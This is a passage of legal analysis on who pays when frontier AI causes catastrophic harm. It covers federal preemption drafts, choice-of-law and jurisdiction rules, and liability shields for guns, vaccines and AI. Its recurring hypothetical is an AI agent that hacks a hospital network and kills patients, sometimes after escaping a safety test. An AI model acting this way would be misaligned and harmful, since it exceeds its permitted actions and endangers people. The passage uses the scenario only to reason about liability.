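The developer could also argue that the ruling obstructs the draft's purpose. DLA Piper explains that the preemption is meant to let the federal government establish testing, evaluation and oversight frameworks. Under *Geier*, a savings clause does not always defeat this kind of argument. But the argument looks weak here, because a developer can pay damages and still follow every federal testing rule.

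The statute would probably fail in the hospital case. It is a law, it singles out AI developers, and it makes them pay for something that happened before release. The state's best argument is that a duty to pay for harm does not *regulate* development. The state would lose that argument if Congress adopted the wording of Trahan's summary, which describes the clause as covering laws "specifically targeting" development, because a statute can target an activity without regulating it.

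If the agent had caused the same harm after the model's release, the state would have a better case, because the draft preserves laws on deployment. The developer would reply that the statute makes it liable for *developing* the model, regardless of when the harm happens. A legislature could reduce the risk of preemption by imposing liability for releasing or running a model instead. The ARCH Act's declaration covers developing, training and releasing, so a judge might strike out developing and training but keep releasing.

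The boundary between development and deployment is unclear even with the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws cover both, and American Action Forum also asks where the line falls in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The families might have an argument even in the hospital case, because the draft would require large developers to publish how they make "both internal and external deployment decisions". That wording implies that a company can deploy a model without releasing it. An agent that does a company's everyday coding probably counts as deployed internally. A model undergoing a safety test probably doesn't, so the draft would do the most damage to statutes meant for accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

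A state could try to protect its statute from preemption by making it general. For example, the legislature could codify the Restatement test for every activity and leave judges to apply it to AI. That would be a law of general applicability, but legislators would lose the certainty that makes a statute attractive.

The three-year limit also favours the court route, because tort cases are slow enough that the preemption might expire before a state's highest court ruled. The draft leaves open whether a state could apply its statute after the preemption expired to an accident that happened while it was in force. Suppose the hospital accident happened in the second year and the families sued in the fourth. The families would argue that the state could now enforce its statute, and the developer would argue that the statute had no effect when the patients died.

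The draft would also make licensed auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, so the families apparently could not sue a careless auditor in either state. It would also replace state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors call this "federalizing" those laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that the bill makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Victims suing for negligence could then cite breaches of the new federal rules, but no longer breaches of those state laws.

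### The AI LEAD Act and the Trump America AI Act

The AI LEAD Act, the Durbin-Hawley bill that treats AI systems as products, would leave far more state law in place. Section 304 of the Senate text would override state law only where it conflicts with the Act, and would let states enact or enforce stronger protections that fit the principles of "harm prevention, accountability, and transparency".

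Both strict liability rules would probably survive, because section 304 permits stronger protections for victims, and strict liability for an activity is one. A developer might still argue that Congress deliberately required victims to prove a defect, and that a state contradicts the bill by dropping that requirement. The statute fits section 304 slightly better than the ruling does, because only legislatures "enact" laws. But the ruling also has support from section 201, which bans contract terms that unreasonably limit liability under the bill "or applicable State law". That ban would make little sense if the bill had eliminated state claims.

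Senator Blackburn's Trump America AI Act copies much of the AI LEAD Act but omits the provision allowing stronger state protections. The U.S. Senate draft's full title, *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, suggests much more preemption than its text provides. Section 734 overrides state law only where it conflicts with the draft's liability rules. Under section 1701, nothing in the draft preempts "any generally applicable law, such as a body of common law".

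That sentence protects the court's ruling well. A developer could object that a ruling about frontier AI is not generally applicable, but the draft lists common law as an example of generally applicable law. The sentence also covers every form of preemption by the draft, which would make the argument that won *Geier* harder for a developer to use.

A statute aimed only at frontier developers is not generally applicable, so it would have to pass the conflict test. It probably would, because a company can obey the federal rules and still pay damages under state law. There is some doubt, though, because the liability part of the draft does not expressly allow stronger state laws. Barnes & Thornburg points out that the parts on child safety and AI companions do, and a developer would argue that Blackburn deliberately left that permission out of the liability part.

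### The Senate talks and Anthropic's bill

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on the most advanced developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators had not published the bill's text.

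The hospital case could depend on whether the proposals override state "requirements", which would threaten the ruling as well as the statute, or only "laws or regulations". The government's power to block models could also let a developer present a decision not to block its model as a form of approval, although *Sprietsma* makes that argument weak.

Anthropic's proposed federal bill, published in October, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026). The Great American AI Act uses nearly the same figures. Such a threshold identifies the dangers a developer has to manage but does not determine whether victims keep their state tort claims, so Congress could combine it with any of the preemption clauses in the table.

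| Proposal | Court's ruling | Legislature's statute | Where the wording leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium (removed by the Senate) | Unclear | Blocked | Whether "law or regulation" included common law |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably survives | Probably blocked for three years if harm comes before release | "Regulating", "remedies", and where development ends |
| AI LEAD Act | Probably survives | Probably survives | Whether dropping the defect requirement is a conflict or a stronger protection |
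| Trump America AI Act draft | Very likely survives | Probably survives | Whether the missing permission for stronger laws matters |
| Senate draft reported in September | Depends on the text | At serious risk | The whole clause, and the effect of federal review |

### One national rule or many state rules

Obernolte and Trahan argue that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so protection should not depend on a person's zip code. Other supporters worry more about the burden on companies. Representative Erin Houchin warns in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could let China get ahead. Senator Bernie Moreno made a similar point about the moratorium, saying that AI does not understand state borders (Fortune,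 2025).

Kevin Frazier applied this argument to liability when he defended the moratorium, warning that liability rules that differ by state would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers most. Weil replied that a moratorium would remove the accountability that state law was beginning to provide without replacing it.

The patchwork argument is strongest against laws that regulate how developers build a model. A company cannot practically train a separate frontier model for each state, so if California required one design and Texas another, Congress would have to choose. Strict liability does not create that problem, because a developer can train one model, sell it everywhere, and pay more when the model causes harm in a state with strict liability. The developer's costs would be less predictable, and a small company might struggle to insure against them, but car makers already sell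 the same car in states with different tort rules.

Opponents of preemption also doubt that Congress would keep its rules up to date. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the Great American AI Act turns a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft does poorly by that measure for victims. Developers could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules, but the money would go to the government, and the families in the hospital case would lose their claim under the state statute.

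Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium in May 2025. The Great American AI Act has much narrower preemption, but state lawmakers objected to it too, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

Some of these objections apply more strongly to the loss of state safety rules than to the loss of state liability. The Great American AI Act would probably preserve a victim's claim in a state whose courts had adopted strict liability. But no state court has yet done so, and the draft would block state legislation, which is the faster route.

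### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027. They are preparing liability bills. An obvious candidate is Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make developers pay for harm their agents cause to outsiders. Trump can veto any of these bills, so each would need his support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

The change of control makes another broad moratorium unlikely, but narrower preemption is still possible. Trahan, a Democrat, helped write the Great American AI Act, and her CLAIM Act could become part of a bargain in which Congress gives victims a federal claim and developers a single national rule. Whether victims gained would depend partly on whether they could still sue under stricter state laws.

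The Great American AI Act already had trouble winning support before the election. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. ArentFox Schiff noted that many observers did not expect it to get out of committee.

The annual defence bill gives the current Congress one more opportunity to pass a preemption clause, because the bill nearly always passes and members often attach unrelated measures to it. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to this year's bill, Gold reported in September (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Such an exemption would change competition law and leave injury claims intact. Congress was still negotiating the bill in early December, so a preemption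 clause could still appear in the final text, with little time to debate whether it should use the word "requirements" or "laws".

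## Which state's law applies when only some states adopt strict liability

If Congress leaves state tort law in place, some states may adopt strict liability for frontier AI while others keep negligence. One accident can hurt people in several states, and courts then use choice-of-law rules to decide which state's law governs each claim.

Suppose a developer based in California runs its model on servers in Texas and sells access to it nationwide. An agent using the model breaks into a hospital group's network and shuts down computers in State A and State B. Sixty patients die in each state, and nobody can show that the developer was negligent. State A makes frontier developers strictly liable, while California, Texas and State B require proof of negligence. At $3 million per death, the State A families could collect $180 million under their own state's law, while the State B families would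 get nothing under theirs.

### Where the families can sue

To hear a case, a court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. A state's courts have *general* jurisdiction over a company that is at home in the state, usually because it is incorporated or headquartered there. Those courts can hear any claim against the company, wherever the harm happened, so all 120 families could sue in California. They could also sue in Delaware if the developer is incorporated there, as many companies are.

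Elsewhere the families need *specific* jurisdiction, which requires a connection between their claim and the company's activities in the state. In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Ford could be sued in Montana and Minnesota over crashes there, even though it had first sold the two cars elsewhere. Ford had advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states for years, and the victims lived and were injured there. The State A families could therefore sue in State A, where the developer sells access to the model that caused the deaths.

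The families would have more trouble suing in State A if the agent had escaped from a test of an unreleased model. The Court in *Ford* did not decide what happens when a company sells the product only in other states. It distinguished *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), in which a police officer seized money from two Nevada residents at Atlanta's airport. They could not sue him in Nevada because he had done nothing there. The developer would compare itself to the officer. The families would answer that its agent had broken into computers in State A, but courts have not settled whether an agent's unplanned actions count as the developer's own contact with a state.

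The State B families generally cannot join the suit in State A. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb Co. v. Superior Court of San Francisco County* (Justia, 2016), 678 people sued over the blood thinner Plavix, but only 86 of them lived in California. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that California's courts could not hear the claims of the others, who had not bought the drug, taken it or fallen ill in the state. Haddad and Igra's *Bristol-Myers Squibb Co. v. Superior Court of California* credits the ruling with restricting "litigation tourism", in which people from many states sued in a few courts they thought would favour them. Plaintiffs from different states can still sue together in a state where the company is incorporated or has its headquarters.

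Texas courts could probably hear claims about an agent that ran on servers there. The families would have little reason to sue there, because Texas's highest court rejected the *Rylands* rule in 1936.

### Suing wherever a company has registered

Robert Mallory blamed his cancer on chemicals he had handled for the Norfolk Southern railroad in Ohio and Virginia. He lived in Virginia, where the railroad then had its headquarters, but he sued in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania requires out-of-state companies to register before doing business there, and under its law, registration gives state courts general jurisdiction over them.

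In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Pennsylvania's consent-by-registration law did not violate the railroad's right to due process. Howe, in *Court upholds state corporate registration law in major personal jurisdiction case*, points out that companies could face suits of all kinds in many more states if other legislatures copied Pennsylvania. Illinois passed a narrower law in August 2025. According to Faegre Drinker's *Illinois Creates Consent by Registration Jurisdiction for Toxic Tort Claims* (2025), it covers only toxic torts, and only if Illinois courts already have jurisdiction over another defendant in the case. The law would not cover the hospital deaths, but it might cover a poisonous leak from a chemical plant run by AI.

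Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote in *Mallory* but doubted that Pennsylvania's law was compatible with the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce. The railroad raised that argument again, and the Court declined to hear it on October 5, 2026, according to WLF's *Norfolk Southern v. Mallory* (2026). The refusal left the argument undecided. *Brief in Opposition*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers Becker, Laidacker and colleagues (2026), describes a dispute over how the railroad had to raise the argument in Pennsylvania, which may have contributed to the refusal.

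The railroad's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Podheiser, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning by law professor Maggie Gardner and co-authors that plaintiffs' lawyers "need only capture a single state legislature". If State A copied Pennsylvania's law, the State B families could sue in State A. But they would gain strict liability only if State A's courts could apply their own state's law to deaths in State B.

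### Three ways to choose a law

The oldest method applies the law of the place where the injury happened. In *Alabama Great Southern Railroad v. Carroll* (1892), railway workers in Alabama failed to notice a defective link between two freight cars. The link broke in Mississippi and injured a brakeman from Alabama. Alabama law would have let him recover from his employer, but the Alabama court applied Mississippi law and he lost. About ten states still use this rule. It is much easier to apply to a death in a hospital than to stolen data, which may have no obvious location.

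Roughly half the states follow the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, published in 1971, under which a judge applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The judge considers where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them was centred. In personal injury cases, the judge applies the law of the state where the injury happened unless another state has a stronger connection. The developer would argue for California law, because it designed and tested the model there. The servers' location in Texas would probably count for little, because the developer could have rented servers almost anywhere.

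Interest analysis starts from the purpose of each state's rule. State A adopted strict liability to compensate people hurt there and to make developers reduce the danger. California's negligence rule protects companies that take reasonable care. Applying either law to a death in State A would serve that law's purpose, so the two states have a real conflict. California's courts resolve such conflicts by asking which state's policy would be undermined more if they didn't apply that state's law.

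Each side could cite a California Supreme Court decision. In *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976), a Nevada casino served alcohol to a Californian couple, who drove home drunk and injured a motorcyclist in California. Nevada did not make bars pay for such injuries, but the court applied California's stricter law, partly because the casino had advertised to Californians. The State A families would make the same argument against a developer that sells to people in State A. The developer would cite *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), which involved a Californian who had breathed asbestos in Oklahoma decades earlier. The court refused to apply California law because Oklahoma had the stronger interest in conduct within its borders. *Bernhard* seems closer to the families' case, since McCann was exposed to the asbestos in the state where the defendant's boiler was being installed, whereas the State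 A patients died far from California.

| Who died, and where | Place of injury | Second Restatement | Interest analysis in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A resident, in State A | Strict liability | Probably strict liability | Probably strict liability, but contested |
| State B resident, in State B | Negligence | Negligence | Negligence |
| State A resident, in State B | Negligence | Probably negligence | Probably negligence |
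| State B resident, in State A | Strict liability | Probably strict liability | Uncertain |

A court in State A that uses interest analysis might apply strict liability in the third row too, because it would give more weight to compensating a State A resident.

### Federal courts and transfers

The developer could often move a case from a State A court to a federal court in State A, but that should not change which state's law applies. In *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a federal court hearing state-law claims must follow the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. Otherwise the outcome of a claim could depend on whether a state or federal court in the same state heard it.

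The developer might then ask for a transfer to San Francisco, where its witnesses are. In *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964), families of people killed in a plane crash in Boston Harbor sued in a federal court in Pennsylvania, and the defendants wanted to move the cases to Massachusetts, which limited damages for deaths. The Supreme Court held that a transfer at the defendants' request does not change which state's law applies. A judge in San Francisco would therefore apply whatever state's law a court in State A would have applied.

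Plaintiffs can benefit from the rule by choosing carefully where they first file. Albert Ferens lost a hand in a harvester in Pennsylvania and missed the state's two-year deadline for an injury claim. He sued in Mississippi, which allowed six years, and then had the case transferred to Pennsylvania. In *Ferens v. John Deere* (1990), the Supreme Court let him keep Mississippi's deadline. Likewise, the State A families would do better to file in State A than in California, even if they expected a California judge to hear the case eventually. They would usually lose this advantage if the first court had no jurisdiction over the developer, as could happen after a test accident.

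### How far the Constitution lets a state's law reach

A state can apply its own law if it has a significant contact with the case, or several contacts that together are significant, so that its choice of law is not arbitrary or unfair. In *Allstate v. Hague* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court let Minnesota apply its law to a widow's insurance claim, although her husband had lived in Wisconsin and died there in a motorcycle accident. Minnesota law, unlike Wisconsin's, let her add together the $15,000 of coverage on each of his three cars. The Court allowed this because he had worked in Minnesota for 15 years, his insurer did business there, and she had since moved there. The main opinion also observed that a resident's death in another state is a contact with the resident's home state. State A could therefore probably apply its law to a resident who died in a hospital in State B.

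The limit has more force in a large case. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), Kansas courts applied Kansas law to thousands of landowners' claims for interest on late gas royalties, although about 97% of the landowners had no apparent connection to Kansas. Texas had never awarded more than 6% interest on such claims, and Kansas awarded much more. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Kansas needed a significant contact with each person's claim. It rejected the "bootstrap" argument that handling a nationwide case gave Kansas more freedom to apply its own law. It also noted that nobody signing a lease elsewhere would have expected Kansas law to control it.

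State A can therefore apply strict liability to the 60 deaths in State A, but it cannot extend that rule to the 60 in State B merely because both groups are suing the same company. State A's law can apply even though the developer did all its work in California. In *Young v. Masci* (1933), a New Jersey man lent his car to someone who drove it to New York and hit a pedestrian. New York law made the owner pay for the driver's carelessness, even though the owner had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court allowed this, reasoning that a person who sets something in motion in one state, whether "a responsible agent or an irresponsible instrument", can be liable for the injury it causes in another.

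Developers may also argue that a strict state law interferes with interstate commerce. Courts have long read the Constitution as limiting such interference even when Congress has passed no law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farm groups challenged California's ban on selling pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, and the groups argued that a state may not in practice control business elsewhere. The U.S. Supreme Court found no near-automatic rule against such control, observing that virtually all state laws have effects beyond their borders. State A's law treats developers alike wherever they are based, so the decision should help State A defend it.

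National Pork Producers Council v. Ross does not remove all risk that a court would strike down a state's strict liability law. Five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade. The producers still lost, partly because Justice Barrett, one of the five, thought a court could not weigh farmers' costs against the moral benefits of treating pigs better. A developer might argue that a court can weigh the cost of AI liability against the value of preventing accidents. The Court also left in place an older objection to laws that directly regulate transactions between parties with no connection to the state.

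### "Accessed from within this State"

The ARCH Act, the model state bill, would cover harm well outside the state that passes it. Section 5(e) in the Future of Life Institute text applies strict liability if the AI model was deployed to, sold in, or "accessed from within this State". The access need not be connected to the harm. If one student in State A had asked the model for help with an essay, the Act as written would cover the 60 deaths in State B.

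State A could not apply the Act that way under *Shutts*, because the student's essay has no connection to the State B families' claims. The answer could change if the access helped cause the deaths, for example if a customer in State A had given the agent the task during which it broke into the hospital network. State A would then have a real connection to every death. The drafters could fix the clause by requiring that the access contribute to the harm.

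The other half of section 5(e) has the same problem, though less obviously. It applies the Act when "one or more" state residents suffered the catastrophic harm, or when any part of the harm happened in the state. Since the Act makes the developer liable for *all* catastrophic harm, one death in State A could make the developer liable under the Act for all the deaths in State B. A judge would probably limit each half of the section to claims connected with State A, and the Act allows a court to strike out an invalid application and keep the rest.

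Counting the State B deaths towards the bill's threshold of 100 is easier to defend, because using them to measure the size of the disaster does not give anyone in State B a claim. The State A deaths alone would fall 40 short, although the State A families could also rely on the disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Could one large state set the national standard?

California's pork law puts pressure on farmers everywhere, because a farmer who breaks the rule loses the whole California market. A liability law puts pressure on a developer only in proportion to the harm it covers. Suppose extra testing would cost $50 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm, spread evenly across the population. If State A has 10% of the population, the testing saves the developer:

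10% × $200 million = $20 million

A developer that cared only about money would skip the testing, because it would pay for itself only if states with at least 25% of the population had strict liability. California, Texas and Florida together have slightly more than that. But if the testing cost $15 million, State A's law alone would make it worthwhile, and people in State B would be safer too, because the developer trains one model for everyone.

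If California adopted strict liability, its law could cover more of the deaths than State A's. The developer makes its decisions in California, so the Constitution would probably let California courts apply strict liability to all 120. California does not use the place-of-injury rule, which would prevent this.

A drug case suggests that judges in the developer's home state may not apply their own state's law. In *Rowe v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (2007), a Michigan man sued a New Jersey company in New Jersey over an acne drug. Michigan protected the makers of federally approved drugs from nearly all such claims, and New Jersey did not. New Jersey's highest court applied Michigan law because Michigan wanted to make drugs easier for its residents to get. A developer would similarly argue that State B kept negligence so that its residents could have cheaper AI. A legislature that wanted its law to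 cover harm in other states would need to say so in the statute.

### Moving away or blocking access

If California adopted strict liability, a developer could weaken the case for applying California law to accidents in other states by moving to Texas. It would have to move the people who make decisions about its models, not just its registered address, and it would still be liable in California for what it did before the move. Moving would not help it avoid State A's law, which depends on where people get hurt.

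Blocking customers in State A would help a developer more. In *Ford*, the Supreme Court noted that a company worried about lawsuits in a state can respond by buying insurance, raising its prices or "severing its connection with the State". Pornhub, for example, blocked visitors from Texas and more than a dozen other states because of laws requiring it to check visitors' ages. But losing State A's customers would be expensive if State A were New York.

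A developer that blocks users in State A might still owe damages to people harmed there. If an agent working for a customer in State B breaks into a hospital in State A, the affected families in State A could sue in California and ask the judge to apply State A's law. Their argument would be weaker than in *Bernhard*, because the developer had tried to avoid State A instead of seeking business there. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot block anyone from using the model.

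### Clauses that choose a court or a law

AI companies' standard terms often require users to sue in California under California law. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court enforced a clause on the back of a ticket that required a Washington State couple to sue in Florida over a fall on a ship. Like an arbitration clause, such a clause would not normally bind people who never agreed to it, such as the dead patients' families. It might bind the hospital group if the group was a customer and sued for its own losses.

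The ARCH Act overrides these clauses, and State A's courts would follow it, but federal courts may not. In *Stewart v. Ricoh* (1988), Alabama law disfavoured clauses that choose a court, but the Supreme Court held that federal law governs whether a federal judge should transfer the case. In *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013), the Court told judges to enforce a valid clause in nearly every case. It also made an exception to *Van Dusen* so that the court receiving the case applies its own state's choice-of-law rules. A user in State A could therefore end up in California with a weaker argument for strict liability than someone injured in the same accident who never agreed to the clause.

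### Class actions when state laws differ

A class action lets one person sue on behalf of many others if their claims have enough in common. Baker McKenzie's *Limits in Certifying State Antitrust Law Indirect Purchaser Classes* (2015) explains that, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Shutts*, courts usually limit a class suing under a state's antitrust law to that state's residents.

Courts have ruled much the same way in injury cases. In *Rhone-Poulenc* (1995), Judge Posner broke up a nationwide class of people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from blood products. The trial judge had planned to instruct the jury on a single blend of the states' negligence laws, which Posner compared to Esperanto. The states' laws would differ more in the hospital case, because a jury applying State A's law would not need to consider whether the developer was careful, while that would be the main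 issue under State B's law.

Lawyers for owners of Ford Explorers and Firestone tyres tried to avoid the problem by asking the court to apply the law of the companies' home states to every owner. The trial judge agreed, but the Seventh Circuit reversed in *Bridgestone/Firestone* (2002) because Indiana, where the case was pending, would apply the law of each place where owners had suffered a loss.

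The State A families could ask to be certified as a separate class, but with $3 million at stake each, they could also afford to sue individually. Federal courts often send such suits to one judge for the early stages, and each suit keeps the choice-of-law rules of the court where it was filed. People with small losses depend more on a class. If the same agent had cut off electricity to a million homes and cost each household $200, few households would hire a lawyer, and the households in State B would still have to prove negligence.

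## Liability shields and safe harbours

A legislature can stop accident victims from using whichever state's law governs the accident. A liability shield is a statute that bars or narrows suits against an industry, while a safe harbour protects only the companies that meet its conditions. Congress shielded vaccine makers in 1986 and gun makers in 2005. Legislators have since proposed similar protection for AI developers.

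### Guns: a general bar with six exceptions

Courts had mostly rejected the claim that selling handguns is abnormally dangerous, but starting in 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun makers on other theories, such as nuisance and careless distribution. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. In its findings, Congress worried that "a maverick judicial officer or petit jury" would expand liability in ways no legislature had contemplated.

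The general bar in the U.S. Code covers any civil suit against a maker or seller of guns or ammunition over harm from their criminal or unlawful misuse. It applies in state and federal courts, and to suits by governments as well as victims. Judges also had to dismiss pending suits. New York City had sued gun makers in 2000 and lost its case this way in 2008.

A suit can go ahead if it fits one of these exceptions:

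- a court has convicted the defendant of knowingly supplying a gun for a serious crime;
- a seller gave a gun to someone it should have known was likely to misuse it, or was negligent because it broke a safety law;
- a maker or seller knowingly broke a law on how companies sell or market guns, and doing so was a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a close enough cause for the law to count;
- the defendant broke a contract or warranty;
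- a defect caused the injury during foreseeable use, unless someone fired the gun in a criminal act;
- the U.S. Attorney General is enforcing federal gun law.

No exception covers strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, so the claim that Judge Mentz allowed to proceed in 1983 would fail today. A state supreme court could not revive it. A legislature would struggle to, because the third exception requires a knowing violation, and a statute that only makes a company pay for harm contains no prohibition for the company to violate.

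States have had more success with statutes that forbid particular conduct. Families of Sandy Hook school shooting victims argued that Remington had marketed its rifle in breach of Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The state's highest court let that claim proceed in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. New York and several other states have since passed laws on how gun companies must behave, partly so that victims can use the exception. Everytown Law's *2026 PLCAA Manual* (2026), a guide from a gun control group, accepts that the shield has led judges to dismiss some good cases but emphasises that it does not give absolute immunity.

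### Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson

The third exception reached the Supreme Court when Mexico sued seven American gun companies for helping dealers sell guns unlawfully to suppliers of drug cartels. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts dismissed the suit and an appeals court revived part of it. On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the 2005 Act barred the suit, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

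The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints most of Justice Kagan's reasoning. She had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But a company aids a crime only if it takes part in the crime and wants it to succeed. Kagan contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy from a 1943 case that had sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 morphine tablets a month and offered him discounts to buy more. The gun makers sold to independent distributors and treated rogue dealers the same as honest ones. Mexico had not identified the rogue dealers or any particular sale. Kagan wrote that if Mexico's suit fitted the exception to gun makers' immunity from suit, the exception "would swallow most of the rule".

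Justice Jackson agreed, but her reason bears more directly on the choice between courts and legislatures. She thought Congress had passed the Act so that elected officials, not judges, would decide what gun companies owe the public, and that Mexico wanted to turn courts into "common-law regulators". Justice Thomas suggested that a plaintiff may need an earlier court finding that the company broke the law, a condition few victims could meet.

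An AI shield with the same exception would allow few claims over criminal misuse. A developer that knows some of its customers are hackers, but treats them like any other customer, would be in much the same position as the gun makers. Victims would need a statute that required developers to take steps such as suspending an account after a warning, and proof that the developer knowingly violated it.

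The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would limit the third exception to statutes that impose "specific and concrete obligations" on gun companies, and would exclude claims based on nuisance or negligence. It would expressly override state laws that make gun companies liable for criminal misuse, including laws that apply to every industry. Judges would again have to dismiss pending suits that the wider shield covered, and a company that won under the Act could make the victim pay its legal fees.

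### Vaccines: a tax in place of most lawsuits

In the early 1980s, parents began suing over the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 suits a year. Two of the three American makers stopped selling the vaccine, and the third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 requires most people who say a vaccine injured them to claim first from a federal fund, which Congress finances with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. A claimant does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. If the injury is on an official list and began within the listed time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant has to prove causation. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, up to $250,000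 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death.

Between 1988 and 2025 the programme paid more than $5 billion. Claimants won or settled roughly 12,000 of about 25,000 decided cases. In about 60% of the awards, the government settled without accepting that the vaccine had caused the injury.

A claimant who loses, or who rejects an award, can then sue the manufacturer, but only on limited grounds. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures in 1992, after a DTP injection at six months old. The fund refused to pay, so her parents sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, arguing that it could have sold a safer design. The Act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" in a vaccine with proper preparation and warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held 6–2 that this rules out every claim about a vaccine's design. Justice Sotomayor objected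 that this left nobody responsible for making manufacturers improve their designs, because federal regulators do not require the safest one. People can still sue over a contaminated batch or a failure to warn doctors.

The vaccine shield gave many victims something close to strict liability, with a compensation fund paying instead of the manufacturer. The law that shielded the gun industry created no such fund for people shot by criminals. It did require dealers to supply a lock or other safety device with each handgun, but Congress has never given the federal consumer product safety agency authority over guns. Vaccine makers, by contrast, already needed a federal licence for each product, and the 1986 Act added duties to keep records and report injuries.

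### Supply, safety and compensation afterwards

The liability shield probably helped vaccine supply, though not on its own. Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the shield, and found that new clinical trials rose about two and a half times. Even with the shield, shortages in 2001 and 2002 affected vaccines against eight of the 11 diseases for which American children were routinely vaccinated, mainly because of production problems and a manufacturer that left the market.

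The safety evidence is weaker. Gayle DeLong (2018) found more reports of adverse events for vaccines that regulators licensed after the Act than for older ones. Her data came from a system that accepts unverified reports, which cannot show that a vaccine caused the problem. In the 1990s, after gaining protection from liability, manufacturers replaced the old whooping cough vaccine with one that had fewer side effects. By then, government purchasing and federal licensing may have mattered more than lawsuits.

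Law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom (2015) found that the fund had not delivered the quick, simple payments Congress promised. Cases often took years and became adversarial. Even so, the fund has paid thousands of people who would have struggled to prove a defect.

Researchers know less about the effects of the gun industry's liability shield. American companies made about 3.2 million guns in 2005 and 11.5 million in 2016, but fear of new gun laws drove much of the demand, so the shield may have had little to do with the increase. Some evidence suggests that lawsuits had made dealers more careful. Daniel Webster and colleagues (2006) found that the flow of new guns to criminals in Chicago fell by about 46% after police stings caught dealers making illegal sales and the city sued. The stings and the suit happened at about the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. Similar action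 in Gary, Indiana, had no clear effect.

### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that would shield AI developers from liability for the largest accidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, covers any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. If such a company publishes a safety protocol and a report on the model, it "shall not be held liable for critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

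A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The hospital break-in would qualify, since hacking is a crime.

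The threshold works in the opposite direction from the one in the ARCH Act, the model state bill. Suppose a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, lets an agent shut down a hospital's computers. If 99 patients die and nobody else is seriously hurt, their families can sue for negligence, and the developer owes $297 million at $3 million per death. If one more patient dies, it owes nothing. The developer would therefore have a reason to prove that its model had hurt more people than the families claimed.

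The conditions for the shield are easy to meet. The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for dangers and what it does about them, but the bill sets no minimum for either, so a developer that promises less has less to comply with. The developer must have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so it would not lose the shield for ignoring its own monitoring plan afterwards, although that might be evidence of recklessness. It need not publish anything for a new model that it reasonably expects to pose no materially different risks from one it has already evaluated, and it may redact trade secrets from what it does publish.

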